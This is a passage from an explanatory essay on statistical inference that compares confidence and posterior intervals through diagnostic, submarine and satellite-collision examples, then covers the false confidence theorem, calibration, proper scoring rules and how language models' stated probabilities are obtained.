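The probability here is over the records that the system might collect. A posterior interval instead satisfies, for every record,

P(p is in the interval | record) = 0.95

This probability is over the values of p, given the prior and the model. Under a uniform prior, each number of positives from 0 to 10 has a probability of 1/11 before the system sees the data. Whichever number occurs, p has a 95% probability of lying in the interval, so the overall probability that the interval will contain p is guaranteed to be 95% too. This is the average coverage over all values of p, weighted by the prior, and the coverage can be much lower for some of them.

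| Method, with 10 cases | Coverage if p is 0.9 | Average coverage over a uniform prior | Lowest coverage for any p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal formula | 65.0% | 77% | Approaches 0 |
| Exact (Clopper–Pearson) | 98.7% | 98.4% | At least 95% |
| Posterior from a uniform prior | 93.0% | 95.0% | 0 |

The zero in the last row occurs when p is very close to 0 or 1. If p is 0.001, a 10-case record will usually have no positives, and the posterior interval then starts at 0.0023. Intervals from records with more positives start even higher, so the interval never contains p. Starting the interval at 0 whenever there are no positives would fix this case.

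The two guarantees suit different users. A company might build a system to estimate p for thousands of diseases, using 10 cases of each. If the values of p are spread evenly between 0 and 1, about 95% of the posterior intervals will contain p, and they will be narrower on average than the exact confidence intervals. But if most of the diseases have a p of around 0.001, nearly all the posterior intervals will miss it. The exact intervals would still contain p at least 95% of the time, because their coverage doesn't depend on how the values of p are distributed.

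A simulation can therefore favour a Bayesian method by drawing the true values from that method's prior. Bowyer and colleagues drew 100 values of a language model's true accuracy from a uniform distribution, and generated 200 sets of results for each value at each of four test lengths, from 3 to 100 questions. Even with 100 questions, the normal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Wilson's intervals and the posterior intervals from a uniform prior both did well.

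This is a fair test of the normal formula and of Wilson's method. The posterior intervals were almost certain to pass it, because their average coverage over a uniform distribution must be 95%. Bowyer and colleagues also tried other distributions of true accuracy, which is a more informative test of the posterior intervals. They recommend either Wilson's method or the posterior interval for simple cases like this one. For more complicated cases, such as tests with several questions about the same passage, they prefer Bayesian methods.

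### How researchers read confidence intervals

Many researchers read a confidence interval as if it were a posterior interval. In *Robust misinterpretation of confidence intervals* (2014), Hoekstra, Morey and colleagues surveyed psychology students and researchers in the Netherlands. The sample was 442 first-year students who had not studied statistical inference, 34 master's students and 120 researchers, two of whom they later excluded. Everyone read about a professor who reports a 95% confidence interval of 0.1 to 0.4 for a mean, then marked six statements about it as true or false. All six were false by the survey's standard.

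| | First-year students | Master's students | Researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of statements marked true | 3.51 | 3.24 | 3.45 |
| Agreed that the mean has a 95% probability of lying between 0.1 and 0.4 | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Marked all six statements false | 2% | 0% | 3% |

Researchers who rated themselves as more experienced in statistics did no better. Someone who answered by tossing a coin would mark three of the six statements true on average, and mark all six false 1.6% of the time. The results are therefore not far from what we would expect if many people were guessing.

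García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana (2016), in *The Interpretation of Scholars' Interpretations of Confidence Intervals*, criticised the survey for having no correct statements and no "don't know" option, so that any guess of "true" counted as a misreading. They repeated the survey in Madrid with 313 first-year and 158 master's students, adding two statements they considered correct. The first-year students accepted correct and incorrect statements at about the same rate, as expected of people who had never encountered confidence intervals. The master's students were somewhat more likely to accept the correct ones. When asked afterwards which questions they would rather have skipped, 12.5% of the master's students who replied chose all eight.

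This shows that the original survey couldn't separate misunderstanding from ignorance, but it doesn't show that the master's students understood confidence intervals. After García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana removed the answers that students would rather have skipped, acceptance rates rose for correct and incorrect statements alike. One of the statements they counted as correct is also doubtful, because it gives a probability of 0.95 that the mean lies between 0.1 and 0.4, which is hard to distinguish from the reading that Neyman rejected.

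The psychologists Jeff Miller and Rolf Ulrich raised a related objection that respondents might have understood some of the statements in a way that made them true, for example as referring to the share of all such claims that are correct. Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues replied in *Continued misinterpretation of confidence intervals* (2015) that nothing in the data suggested this, and that such readings merely repeat the definition of a confidence interval and give no information about where the mean is.

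Later surveys have mostly found similar difficulties. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed about 12 studies of how people interpret confidence intervals, with more than 5,700 participants in total. In two Chinese studies, with 362 and 1,479 participants, about nine in ten people accepted at least one false statement, but guessing would produce an even higher rate. Studies that used other kinds of questions are more convincing evidence of misunderstanding. In surveys of American medical residents and nursing teachers, for example, between 12% and 46% answered questions about confidence intervals correctly.

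Another common mistake is to think that 95% of repeat studies would produce an average inside the original interval. The true figure is about 83%, because the original average and the new one both vary. Some of the people who write questions about these intervals also disagree about the answers. Lytsy and colleagues describe a study that counted the posterior reading as correct.

The harm from reading a 95% confidence interval as a posterior interval depends on the prior. The exact interval for seven positives in 10 runs from 0.348 to 0.933. With a uniform prior, the probability that p lies in that range is about 98%, so a doctor who took it to be 95% would be slightly too cautious. If the doctor had good reason to think the disease very rare and started with a Beta(1, 149) prior, the probability would be practically zero.

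## Cases where the two kinds of interval disagree

In some problems, a confidence interval and a posterior interval computed from the same data differ widely, and a statistician has to choose between them. The choice depends on whether the guarantee should hold over repeated use of the procedure or for the data in hand.

### Two bubbles from a lost submarine

The standard example against confidence intervals goes back to B. L. Welch in 1939. Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues retell it as a rescue in *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* (2015). A submarine has lost contact with its support ship, and the rescuers have one chance to drop a line to its hatch, which is exactly halfway along the hull. They see two bubbles, each equally likely to have come from any point along the hull. If we take the submarine's length as 1, each bubble comes from within 1/2 of the hatch.

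Each bubble is as likely to come from one side of the hatch as from the other, so there is a 50% chance that the two come from opposite sides. The range between the bubbles is therefore a 50% confidence interval for the position of the hatch.

If the bubbles are more than 1/2 apart, they must be on opposite sides of the hatch, so the range between them certainly contains it. If they are 0.1 apart, the hatch must be within 1/2 of both, which leaves a stretch 0.9 long. Under a uniform prior, the hatch is equally likely to be anywhere in that stretch. The range between the bubbles is a ninth of the stretch, so its posterior probability of containing the hatch is 11%.

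The 50% is still correct as an average. The bubbles are more than 1/2 apart a quarter of the time, and the range then always contains the hatch. In the other three quarters of cases, the range contains it a third of the time, so the overall rate is 1/4 + 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/2.

Other procedures also have 50% coverage:

| 50% procedure | Width, bubbles 0.1 apart | Posterior probability | Width, bubbles 0.9 apart | Posterior probability | Average width |
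|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range between the bubbles | 0.10 | 11% | 0.90 | 100% | 0.33 |
| The same, without impossible positions | 0.10 | 11% | 0.10 | 100% | 0.25 |
| Midpoint ± 0.146 | 0.29 | 33% | 0.29 | 100% | 0.29 |
| Middle half of the possible positions | 0.45 | 50% | 0.05 | 50% | 0.33 |

Bubbles that are far apart locate the hatch precisely, yet they give the widest range in the first row. The second procedure can produce the same interval from two bubbles close together, when it probably doesn't contain the hatch, and from two far apart, when it must contain it. Someone who received only the interval couldn't tell which case produced it.

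However, the second procedure is the best of the four by Neyman's standard. Its intervals include each false position less often than those of the other three, and they are on average a quarter shorter than the flat-prior posterior intervals in the last row. Welch concluded that the Bayesian method was "not the best way of constructing confidence limits", and someone who judges a procedure only by its performance over many dives has no reason to disagree.

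A frequentist can also avoid the problem without a prior, by following a suggestion of the statistician Ronald Fisher and requiring 50% coverage among dives with the same distance between the bubbles. That distance doesn't depend on where the hatch is, but it shows how precisely the bubbles locate it. When the bubbles are 0.1 apart, their midpoint is equally likely to be anywhere within 0.45 of the hatch, so the midpoint ± 0.225 contains the hatch half the time. Doing this for every distance gives the intervals in the last row.

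This is a good answer for the submarine, and rescuers with a single line to drop should take the spacing into account. But some problems have no feature like the spacing to condition on, and others have several that lead to different intervals. Neyman's theory also doesn't require anyone to look for such a feature.

Morey and colleagues find a similar problem in an interval that psychologists use for ω², the share of an outcome's variation that comes from differences between groups. In their example, three groups of 10 people have averages so similar that chance alone would produce larger differences 84% of the time. The 68% confidence interval for ω² runs from 0 to 0.01, which looks very precise. If the averages were slightly closer together, the 68% interval would be empty, but a 70% interval would not. The interval is narrow because almost every value of ω² makes such small differences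 unlikely. A posterior interval from a standard prior is much wider.

### Ten patients, or three negatives

Suppose two hospitals each recorded seven positives and three negatives. The first planned to test ten patients. The second planned to stop at its third negative, which came with the tenth patient.

An exact confidence interval depends on results that could have occurred but didn't, and these differ between the plans. At the first hospital, a result at least as high as the observed one means seven or more positives in 10 tests. At the second, it means seven or more positives before the third negative, which requires at least seven positives in the first nine tests.

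| | Planned 10 patients | Planned to stop at third negative |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of 7 or more positives if p is 0.5 | 17.2% | 9.0% |
| Exact 95% confidence interval | 0.348 to 0.933 | 0.400 to 0.933 |
| 95% posterior interval, uniform prior | 0.390 to 0.891 | 0.390 to 0.891 |

The probability of the observed record is 120 × p⁷(1 − p)³ under the first plan and 36 × p⁷(1 − p)³ under the second. The constants 120 and 36 cancel when a Bayesian rescales the posterior, so the plan makes no difference. (It would matter to someone who derived the prior by Harold Jeffreys's rule, which gives a different prior for each plan.)

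Bayesians count this in their favour. Both hospitals had the same results in the same number of patients, and a researcher's intentions can't have affected anyone's disease. A researcher who stopped because the money ran out may never have had a definite plan, in which case it isn't clear which confidence interval is right.

Frequentists reply that the plan affects how often a method misleads people. Suppose a researcher takes measurements with normally distributed errors, calculates the usual 95% interval after each one, and stops as soon as the interval excludes zero. If the true value is zero, the chance of stopping within 10 measurements is 19%, and the chance of stopping within 100 is 37%. A researcher who never gives up is certain to get an interval that excludes zero eventually. The posterior interval from a flat prior has the same endpoints, with no correction for the repeated looks.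 A frequentist can correct for them by using wider intervals, but has to know the plan.

Bayesians attribute this failure to the prior. A correct prior guarantees average coverage of 95% under any stopping rule that depends only on the data. But a flat prior gives no probability to the value being exactly zero, which is the case the critic has chosen. A prior that gives that value positive probability offers some protection. For example, a system could compare the hypothesis that p is exactly 0.5 with a uniform distribution over p. If p is 0.5, the chance that the data will ever favour the uniform alternative by 20 to 1 is at most 5%, however long someone keeps collecting data.

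A frequentist can therefore guard against a researcher who stops collecting data at a convenient moment, given an honest account of when the researcher planned to stop. A Bayesian can do the same with a prior that gives substantial probability to the possibility the researcher hopes to rule out.

### Satellites that look safer when tracking is worse

The best-known case against posterior intervals comes from satellite operation. Operators have to decide whether to move a satellite when another object will pass close by. Tracking predicts the object's position relative to the satellite at closest approach. Operators usually treat this position as a point in a plane, with a normally distributed error of standard deviation σ in each direction. The two objects collide if the true distance between them is less than their combined radius, R.

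The standard collision probability comes from centring a normal distribution on the predicted position and finding how much of it lies within R of a direct hit. Morris, Hejduk and Newman, in *Issues with Satellite Collision Risk Aggregation*, explain that this is a posterior probability with a hidden flat prior over the plane. If the prediction is itself a direct hit, the probability of a collision is

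1 − exp(−R²/(2σ²))

Operators commonly act if the probability is above one in 10,000. The last column shows how often they would act if the objects were really heading for a direct hit.

| Tracking error σ | Collision probability if the prediction is a direct hit | Share of true direct hits above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Equal to R | 39% | Practically all |
| 10 × R | 0.5% | 98% |
| 50 × R | 0.02% | 50% |
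| 100 × R | 0.005% | None |

When the error is 10 times the combined radius, the calculation gives a 99.5% probability that the objects will miss each other, even though the best estimate is that they will collide. When the error is more than about 71 times the radius, no prediction can give a collision probability high enough for the operator to act.

Carpenter, Davison and colleagues (2025), in *Inference on the Miss Distance in a Conjunction*, simulated the case in the second row, using a 10-metre radius and a 100-metre error. Of 10,000 predictions for a true direct hit, 2% gave a collision probability below one in 10,000. Someone who expected this threshold to miss one collision in 10,000 would be wrong by a factor of 200. Morris and colleagues made a similar calculation from tracking records for 2021 to 2024, assuming that operators decide a day in advance. On average, the threshold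 would have flagged 71% of direct hits on the Terra satellite and 39% of those on the Fermi gamma-ray telescope.

Confidence and posterior intervals for the distance between two satellites can lead to different conclusions about whether a collision is plausible. Cunen, Hjort and Schweder (2020), in *Confidence in confidence distributions!*, consider two satellites with a combined radius of 2.00 and a true distance of 1.99, so they only just collide. The predicted distance is 5.00 and the error is 2.5. The 90% posterior interval runs from 2.01 to 9.57, which excludes the true distance and every other distance at which they would collide. The 90% confidence interval runs from 0 to 8.63, which includes all of those distances.

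Carpenter and colleagues point out that, for the position itself, the confidence region and the posterior region under a flat prior are the same ellipse. The two methods disagree only about the distance. A prior that is flat over the plane gives more probability to large distances, because there is more area far from the satellite than close to it. Random error also adds 2σ², on average, to the square of the predicted distance. A correction would subtract this amount, but the posterior adds another 2σ² on average.

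### What the false confidence theorem proves

Balch, Martin and Ferson (2019) call this problem false confidence in *Satellite conjunction analysis and the false confidence theorem*. They prove that it affects any method that turns data into an ordinary continuous probability distribution over an unknown. For any posterior probability below 1, such as 99%, and any frequency below 1, such as 99.9%, some false hypothesis will receive at least that probability in at least that share of repeated samples.

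We can see why from the diagnostic example. Suppose p is really 0.7, and consider the false hypothesis that p is not within 0.0001 of 0.7. A system that starts with a uniform prior and sees 10 cases will give this hypothesis a probability of at least 99.94%, however many of the cases are positive. This happens because the range around 0.7 is so narrow that the system gives it very little probability. By making the range even narrower, we can bring the probability of the false hypothesis as close to 1 as we like.

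This alone is no reason to distrust the system. A commenter on *The false confidence theorem and Bayesian reasoning*, a LessWrong post, compares it to drawing a small circle around a bullet hole and noting that, before the shot, we would have been almost sure the bullet would land outside it. The satellite case is more worrying because operators choose the hypothesis "no collision" for practical reasons, before they see any data.

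Carmichael and Williams (2018), in *An exposition of the false confidence theorem*, found that the more extreme cases involve non-linear functions of several unknowns, such as a distance calculated from two coordinates. Martin (2024), in *Which statistical hypotheses are afflicted with false confidence?*, concedes that it is in a sense "obvious" that such hypotheses exist, and looks for the ones that matter. For normal errors and a flat prior, he proves that false confidence affects any hypothesis that the true value lies outside a convex region, such as a disc, when that value is actually on the region's edge. If the true distance is exactly R and the error is also R, the posterior probability that the distance is greater than R never falls below 0.6. Hypotheses with a straight boundary, such as "the object will pass to the east", are not affected. Martin suspects that all others have at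 least a mild form of the problem.

*Possibilistic inferential models* (2025) also uses 1,000 simulated data sets, analysed with a standard default prior, to counter the objection that only trivial hypotheses are affected.

### Whether the low number is a mistake

Many people defend the low collision probability as correct. Hejduk, Snow and Newman, in *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for “Dilution Region” Events*, compare the satellites to two cars in a large car park. If all we know is that both are somewhere in it, they are probably not next to each other. Hejduk and colleagues accept that this doesn't show the cars are far apart, and that better information might reveal they are adjacent. They still conclude that operators should treat a low probability that comes from poor tracking like any other low probability.

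Carpenter and colleagues estimate that if true positions are spread evenly over the region that operators screen, about one close approach in a million is a collision. If we start from that probability, poor tracking data should leave us close to it, and a tracker that provides no information should leave it unchanged.

This can be true even if operators miss every collision. A billion such approaches would include about 1,000 collisions, and a tracker with an error of 100 × R would lead operators to dismiss all of them, yet "safe" would still be the right verdict 99.9999% of the time. The posterior probability describes how often approaches that look like this one end in a collision, which is what an operator needs to know when deciding whether this approach justifies using fuel. The theorem concerns how often a method is wrong when a particular hypothesis is false. A regulator needs that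 kind of error rate to know what share of collisions operators will avoid.

The Bayesian defence works only if the prior matches how often each position occurs. *Calibrating Bayesian Inference* (2025) attributes false confidence to a misspecified prior. It also notes that if the truth is a single fixed value, no prior that spreads its probability can be correct. Critics who test a method on satellites that are always about to collide are therefore testing it under conditions where the prior is wrong.

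Nobody seems to have the right prior for real satellites, though. Morris and colleagues point out that a flat prior over an infinite plane amounts to certainty that there will be no collision. Carpenter and colleagues tried to estimate a better prior from past close approaches, but got surprisingly small values, which they thought might be due to numerical problems. Morris and colleagues tried the same method on data from the Hubble telescope and got such a poor fit that they suspected a mistake in their own work.

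### The price of avoiding false confidence

One alternative is to presume a collision until the data rule it out. For a direct hit, the probability of predicting a miss distance of x or more is exp(−x²/(2σ²)). The operator moves the satellite unless this p-value, calculated for the observed prediction, is below a chosen threshold. With a threshold of one in 10,000, the method detects 99.99% of direct hits, however poor the tracking, provided that σ is correct. But a preliminary NASA analysis reported by Morris and colleagues suggests that operators would need about eight times as many manoeuvres. Raising the threshold to 0.1 would reduce the number of manoeuvres and still detect at least as many collisions, on average, as the current method.

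Hejduk and Snow (2024), in *Setting the Bar for the Replacement of the Probability of Collision Metric*, defend presuming a miss. Manoeuvres use fuel and interrupt a satellite's work, and with poor tracking data operators may be unable to tell reliably which manoeuvre would be safer. They also cite a simulated catalogue in which about 92% of the objects in low orbit that could disable a satellite are too small to track. Operators already accept the risk from those objects, so it would be odd to demand large manoeuvres whenever the data on a tracked object are poor.

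Martin and his collaborators propose dropping the rule that the probabilities of "collision" and "no collision" must add to 1. Their possibilistic method scores each possible true position from 0 to 1 by how well it explains the prediction. A hypothesis gets support only if every position that contradicts it explains the prediction badly. *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens* (2026) argues that this requirement prevents many weak explanations from adding up to strong support, as they can in a posterior.

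Suppose the prediction is a direct hit and the error is 10 × R. A true direct hit would fit this prediction perfectly, with a score of 1, so "no collision" gets no support. The best-fitting position without a collision, just outside R, scores 0.995, so "collision" gets support of only 0.005. The method in effect reports a collision probability somewhere between 0.5% and 100%. It guarantees that a false hypothesis will receive support of 95% or more in at most 5% of samples. The interval fairly reflects how little can be learned from the tracking, but the operator can't use it to decide whether to fire the thrusters.

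Cunen and colleagues prefer a confidence distribution, which looks like a posterior but gives intervals for the distance with correct coverage. In their example, it assigns a confidence of 22% to a collision, while the posterior probability is just under 5%. Martin notes that the theorem still applies to confidence distributions, because they are also ordinary probability distributions, so false hypotheses that aren't about intervals of distance can still receive high confidence.

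### When the stated error is too small

None of these methods helps if the error model is wrong. According to Hejduk and Snow, questionable tracking and poor forecasts of space weather often add errors that the stated σ doesn't fully include. Suppose the true error is twice the stated one in every direction. The confidence ellipse and the posterior ellipse for the object's position are still identical, and both are too small:

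| Stated level of both ellipses | Actual share of ellipses that contain the true position |
|---|---|
| 95% | 53% |
| 99.99% | 90% |

If the stated error is half the true one, an ellipse that should miss the true position with probability α actually misses with probability α^(1/4). An operator who expected to overlook one direct hit in 10,000 by the p-value method would overlook one in 10. More tracking would make both ellipses smaller, but they would miss just as often if the stated error were still half the true one. Statisticians could allow for an unknown error size in either method, but they would first have to suspect that the stated one was wrong. They could check it by comparing earlier predictions with where the objects went.

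## What calibration shows about a point probability

A single probability is hard to check against one outcome. If a system gives a patient a 70% chance of disease and the patient is healthy, the report wasn't necessarily wrong, because 30% of such patients should be healthy. But an evaluator can collect all the cases in which the system reported 70% and count how many patients had the disease. If about 70% did, and the system's other probabilities also match the observed frequencies, the system is calibrated.

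Calibration compares beliefs with frequencies, so both camps can accept it as a test. Van Fraassen's *Calibration* (1983) proposes it as the standard by which a frequentist should judge personal opinions. On the belief side, Ramsey, as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, said the best degree of confidence that a yellow toadstool is unwholesome is the proportion of yellow toadstools that are. Dawid's *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) points out that the test doesn't require repeated trials under constant conditions, so nobody has to decide what the "true" probability of rain was on a given day.

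Some subjectivists disagree. *The calibration question* (1984) objects that a limiting frequency has no relevance to the probability of any particular event. That may be so, but a doctor with two systems available needs some way to choose between them, and their past reports are an obvious basis for comparison.

### Why it pays to state the probability one holds

The usual way to score a forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the reported probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If a forecaster has a credence of p and reports r, the score it expects is

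p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r²
= (r − p)² + p(1 − p)

The first term is zero only if r equals p, and the second doesn't depend on r. A forecaster with a credence of 0.7 therefore expects a score of 0.21 if it reports 0.7, 0.25 if it reports 0.9, and 0.30 if it reports 1.

A scoring rule with this property is called proper. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) gives the logarithmic score as another example. The plain distance between report and outcome is not proper. The same forecaster would expect a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 0.7 but only 0.30 for reporting 1, so it would do best to exaggerate. A proper rule gives a forecaster a reason to report its credence, whether or not that credence is accurate.

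### Calibrated and uninformative

If 70% of patients are positive, a system that reports 70% for everyone is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help a doctor decide whom to treat. The average Brier score distinguishes this system from a better one because it is the sum of a calibration score and a refinement score. The calibration score is the average squared gap between each reported number and the frequency of positives among the cases that received it. The refinement score measures how mixed the outcomes are among cases that received the same number.

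| System | Calibration score | Refinement score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports 70% for everyone | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Reports 90% for half and 50% for the rest, correctly | 0 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Sorts patients the same way, but reports 100% and 40% | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.18 |

The third system is not calibrated, yet it has a better Brier score than the first. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, conclude that the Brier score is a better test of expertise than calibration alone. They also show that miscalibration is easy to repair. Replacing each forecast with the frequency observed after earlier forecasts of the same number removes the calibration part of the Brier score in the long run, whatever the outcomes.

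Nobody can say in advance what a good Brier score would be. Even a forecaster who correctly gives each toss of a fair coin a 0.5 probability of heads scores 0.25. The score is therefore more useful for comparing forecasters on the same cases than for judging one alone.

Calibration does matter to someone who acts on the forecasts. The earlier doctor treats anyone above 25% because missing a sick patient does 3 units of harm and treating a healthy one does 1. If 40% of the patients given a 20% chance are sick, leaving them all untreated does an average of 1.2 units of harm per patient, while treating them all would do 0.6. Foster and Hart (2026) prove in *Proper Calibeating* that forecasts are calibrated if and only if acting on them avoids this kind of loss in every decision problem with bounded stakes. If the reports are calibrated, the doctor can't do better in the long run with any other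 rule that uses only the reported number.

### Calibrated overall, wrong in every subgroup

The doctor may know more than the reported number, though. Suppose a system reports 70% for 1,000 patients:

| Group | Patients | Reported | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 500 | 70% | 450 (90%) |
| Men | 500 | 70% | 250 (50%) |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 70% | 700 (70%) |

The system is calibrated overall but wrong by 20 percentage points for both women and men. Checking women and men separately would reveal this, but errors could still cancel out across age groups within each sex, which is the reference class problem again.

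Checking calibration on a few subgroups may not reveal a predictable pattern. In *Calibration*, Foster and Vohra (2011) describe a sequence that repeats two dry days followed by two wet ones. A forecaster who always gives a 50% chance of rain is calibrated overall, on odd-numbered days, and on even-numbered days, even though it always rains after two dry days.

Forecasts can be calibrated even when they contradict each other. In an example from van Fraassen, a forecaster gives three probabilities on each of 100 days: 30% for rain, 50% for rain or snow, and 30% for rain, snow or hail. The third can't be less likely than the second. But if it never rains, snows on 50 days and hails on 10 others, 60 of the 200 statements given 30% come true, exactly 30%. Van Fraassen avoids this problem by testing each kind of statement separately. He then argues that a forecaster has to obey the rules of probability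 to have any chance of perfect calibration, much as a bettor has to obey them to avoid a sure loss.

### A Bayesian must expect to be calibrated

Dawid proved that a coherent Bayesian who learns each outcome before making the next forecast must be certain of being calibrated in the long run. Each forecast is the forecaster's own credence given everything known at the time, so the forecaster expects the next error to be zero on average, whatever the earlier errors were. Such errors cancel out over time. The result also holds for any infinite selection of forecasts, as long as the forecaster selects each one before seeing its outcome.

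Suppose that each evening a forecaster names a temperature and gives the next day's maximum a 50% chance of exceeding it. According to the forecaster, the results are like independent tosses of a fair coin, so the chance that the maximum exceeds the named temperature on 80 or more of 100 days is less than one in a billion. If the maximum does exceed it that often, most people would conclude that the named temperatures are too low. A coherent forecaster has to treat the record as a fluke and still give a 50% chance that the maximum will exceed the next named temperature, without correcting the forecasts in light of that record.

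Real forecasters are often miscalibrated, and Dawid thought none of them should give that possibility zero probability. The result made him less confident that coherence is always the right standard. He wondered whether a coherent forecaster could avoid the problem by taking their own record into account, but Oakes (1985) proved that none can. Dawid's result depends on feedback. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, show that a coherent forecaster who doesn't learn the outcomes need not expect to be calibrated.

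In a comment published with Dawid's paper, Joseph Kadane replied that the forecaster's certainty is not unreasonable, because it concerns a limit, which no finite record can contradict. But for the same reason, we can't infer anything from it about the forecasts we can check. Kadane gives the example of someone who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and never on an even one. This person is coherent, and so must be certain of being calibrated, but will probably be wrong within days. The certainty comes from coherence alone, so it isn't knowledge of how good one's forecasts are.

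For a machine, this problem can be avoided in practice, because its users don't have to accept the certainty built into it. Dawid notes that they can treat a diagnostic system as provisional, and change or discard it if its predictions fail.

### Calibrated without knowing anything

A good calibration record doesn't prove that a forecaster knows anything about the subject either. *Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) treats forecasting as a game against Nature, which picks the outcomes. If the forecaster follows a fixed rule, Nature can win by making it rain exactly when the forecast is below 50%, so that every forecast is off by at least 50 percentage points.

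The forecaster can prevent this by choosing each forecast partly at random, so that Nature can't know it in advance. Foster and Vohra proved that such a forecaster can become calibrated on any sequence of outcomes, with no knowledge of the weather. Hart (2022), in *Calibrated Forecasts*, reports that journals rejected their paper because the result "cannot be true", and that it took seven years to appear.

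Hart's own proof has two steps:

1. If the forecaster knew Nature's strategy, it could work out the probability of rain each day and report that, rounded to the nearest available number. So for every strategy of Nature's there is a reply that gives good calibration.
2. In a finite game where both sides can randomise, John von Neumann's minimax theorem then guarantees that a single strategy gives equally good calibration against everything Nature could do.

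With N evenly spaced forecasts to choose from, N³ days are enough to reduce the expected average error to 1/N. For example, 1,000 days are enough for an error of 10 percentage points, and a million days for 1 percentage point.

The proof doesn't construct the strategy, but simple methods exist. For example, suppose it has rained too often after forecasts of 60% and too rarely after forecasts of 70%. The forecaster picks one of these two forecasts at random. Rain would improve the record for 70% and worsen the record for 60%, while a dry day would do the opposite. With the right odds, the expected gains and losses nearly cancel, whether or not it rains.

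This method requires the forecaster to see each outcome before making the next forecast. A diagnostic system that reports on 1,000 new patients without feedback can't use it. The system could still be calibrated if it knew the base rate and reported that for every patient.

### Telling experts from impostors

More demanding tests don't solve the problem. Foster and Vohra describe later work showing that a randomised forecaster can also be calibrated on every subsequence that a computer program could pick out in advance. Alvaro Sandroni proved a more general result about any test that always reaches a verdict after a set number of forecasts and is very likely to pass anyone who knows the true probabilities. Someone who knows nothing about those probabilities can pass such a test with the same high probability.

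Researchers have found several ways around this, but all have drawbacks. Some tests can take an extremely long time to expose an impostor. Lance Fortnow and Rakesh Vohra designed a quick test that an impostor could pass only by factoring large numbers, a task for which no efficient method was known. Other tests compare two forecasters and can identify the informed one if there is one, but both may pass if neither is informed.

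Whitmeyer and Zhang (2026), in *Testing Experts Who Can Learn*, define an expert as someone who can gather new information, rather than someone who already knows the probabilities. They ask whether a client can offer a contract that every expert would accept but some charlatans would refuse. If experts can't gather new information, no such contract exists.

If they can, a simple one may work. Suppose one theory gives a new treatment's clinical trial a 75% chance of success and another gives it 25%. An expert can run a pilot study for $1 that points to the right theory 75% of the time. The client pays the expert $7.50 to name the less likely result of the trial, and charges the expert a $16 penalty if that result occurs.

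A charlatan who thinks the theories equally likely has a 50% chance of paying the penalty, and expects to lose 50 cents. An expert with the same opinion can run the study first, which reduces that chance to 37.5%. After paying for the study, the expert expects to gain 50 cents. But a charlatan who is more than about 56% sure of either theory expects a profit and will accept the contract. Whitmeyer and Zhang prove that no contract acceptable to every expert can deter every charlatan.

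### Fifty forecasts at 90%

A calibration figure is only an estimate. Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives each of 50 independent events a 90% chance. We would expect 45 to happen, with a standard deviation of √(50 × 0.9 × 0.1), or about 2.1. There is a 12% chance that 42 or fewer will happen, which would make the forecaster look overconfident by at least six percentage points.

If 43 of the 50 events happen, the observed rate is 86%, and the exact 95% confidence interval runs from 73% to 94%. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would see 43 or fewer events happen 23% of the time. A forecaster whose "90%" events happen 80% of the time would see 43 or more happen 19% of the time, so we can't tell from this record which kind of forecaster produced it. Reducing the standard error of the observed rate to one percentage point takes about 900 forecasts at 90%, and more if the outcomes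 are positively correlated.

Chance gaps between forecasts and observed frequencies also make the calibration score positive, even for a perfectly calibrated forecaster. With 500 forecasts divided among 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%, that forecaster's expected score is about 0.003, equivalent to a typical gap of six percentage points. Using more categories raises the expected score. Using fewer means grouping different forecasts together, which can hide real errors.

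### What a calibrated 70% licenses

If a system is calibrated, a doctor who sees "70%" can conclude that about 70% of the patients who receive that number have the disease. This figure describes a group whose members may have nothing else in common, and it depends on where they come from. Patrone and Kearsley (2025), in *Probabilistic Consistency in Machine Learning and Its Connection to Uncertainty Quantification*, stress that the share of people with a disease is a property of the population and can change while the disease looks the same in each patient. Suppose a system is calibrated in a clinic where half the patients are sick. A report of 70% is then 7/3 times as common among the sick as among the healthy. If a doctor uses the system to screen a population where 5% are sick, and that ratio stays the same, only about 11% of the people given "70%" will have the disease.

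Even in the right population, calibration doesn't make the underlying probability known. In the earlier example, thousands of diseases have values of p spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each has 10 recorded cases. A system with a uniform prior reports 67% for every disease with seven positive cases. About 67% of the next cases of those diseases will be positive, so the system is perfectly calibrated, but p is below 0.5 for about one in nine of them.

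A second system with 1,000 cases of each disease would also be calibrated, and its reports of 67% would nearly always be within a few percentage points of p. Its Brier score over all reports would be somewhat better than the first system's, 0.167 against 0.181. A doctor couldn't tell from even a perfect calibration record which of the two systems produced a "67%".

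## How well language models' stated probabilities hold up

A diagnostic system that counts past cases can show how it arrived at a probability of 70%. A language model such as GPT or Claude writes its answers one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it may attach "70%" to an answer without basing that number on any count. An evaluator can still check whether such numbers are calibrated, but the result depends partly on how the evaluator obtains them from the model.

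### Where a model's 70% comes from

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying these probabilities along an answer gives the probability of the whole answer. Long answers get low probabilities simply because they have more tokens, so researchers often use the geometric mean instead. If an answer has two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4, their product is 0.36 and their geometric mean is 0.6. Either number describes how likely the model is to write those exact words. A model might split its probability between "New York" and "New York City", for example, although both are the same answer.

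Another method is to ask the same question repeatedly and count how many answers agree. If seven of ten answers are "New York", the confidence in that answer is 70%. This also works when a company doesn't let users see the token probabilities.

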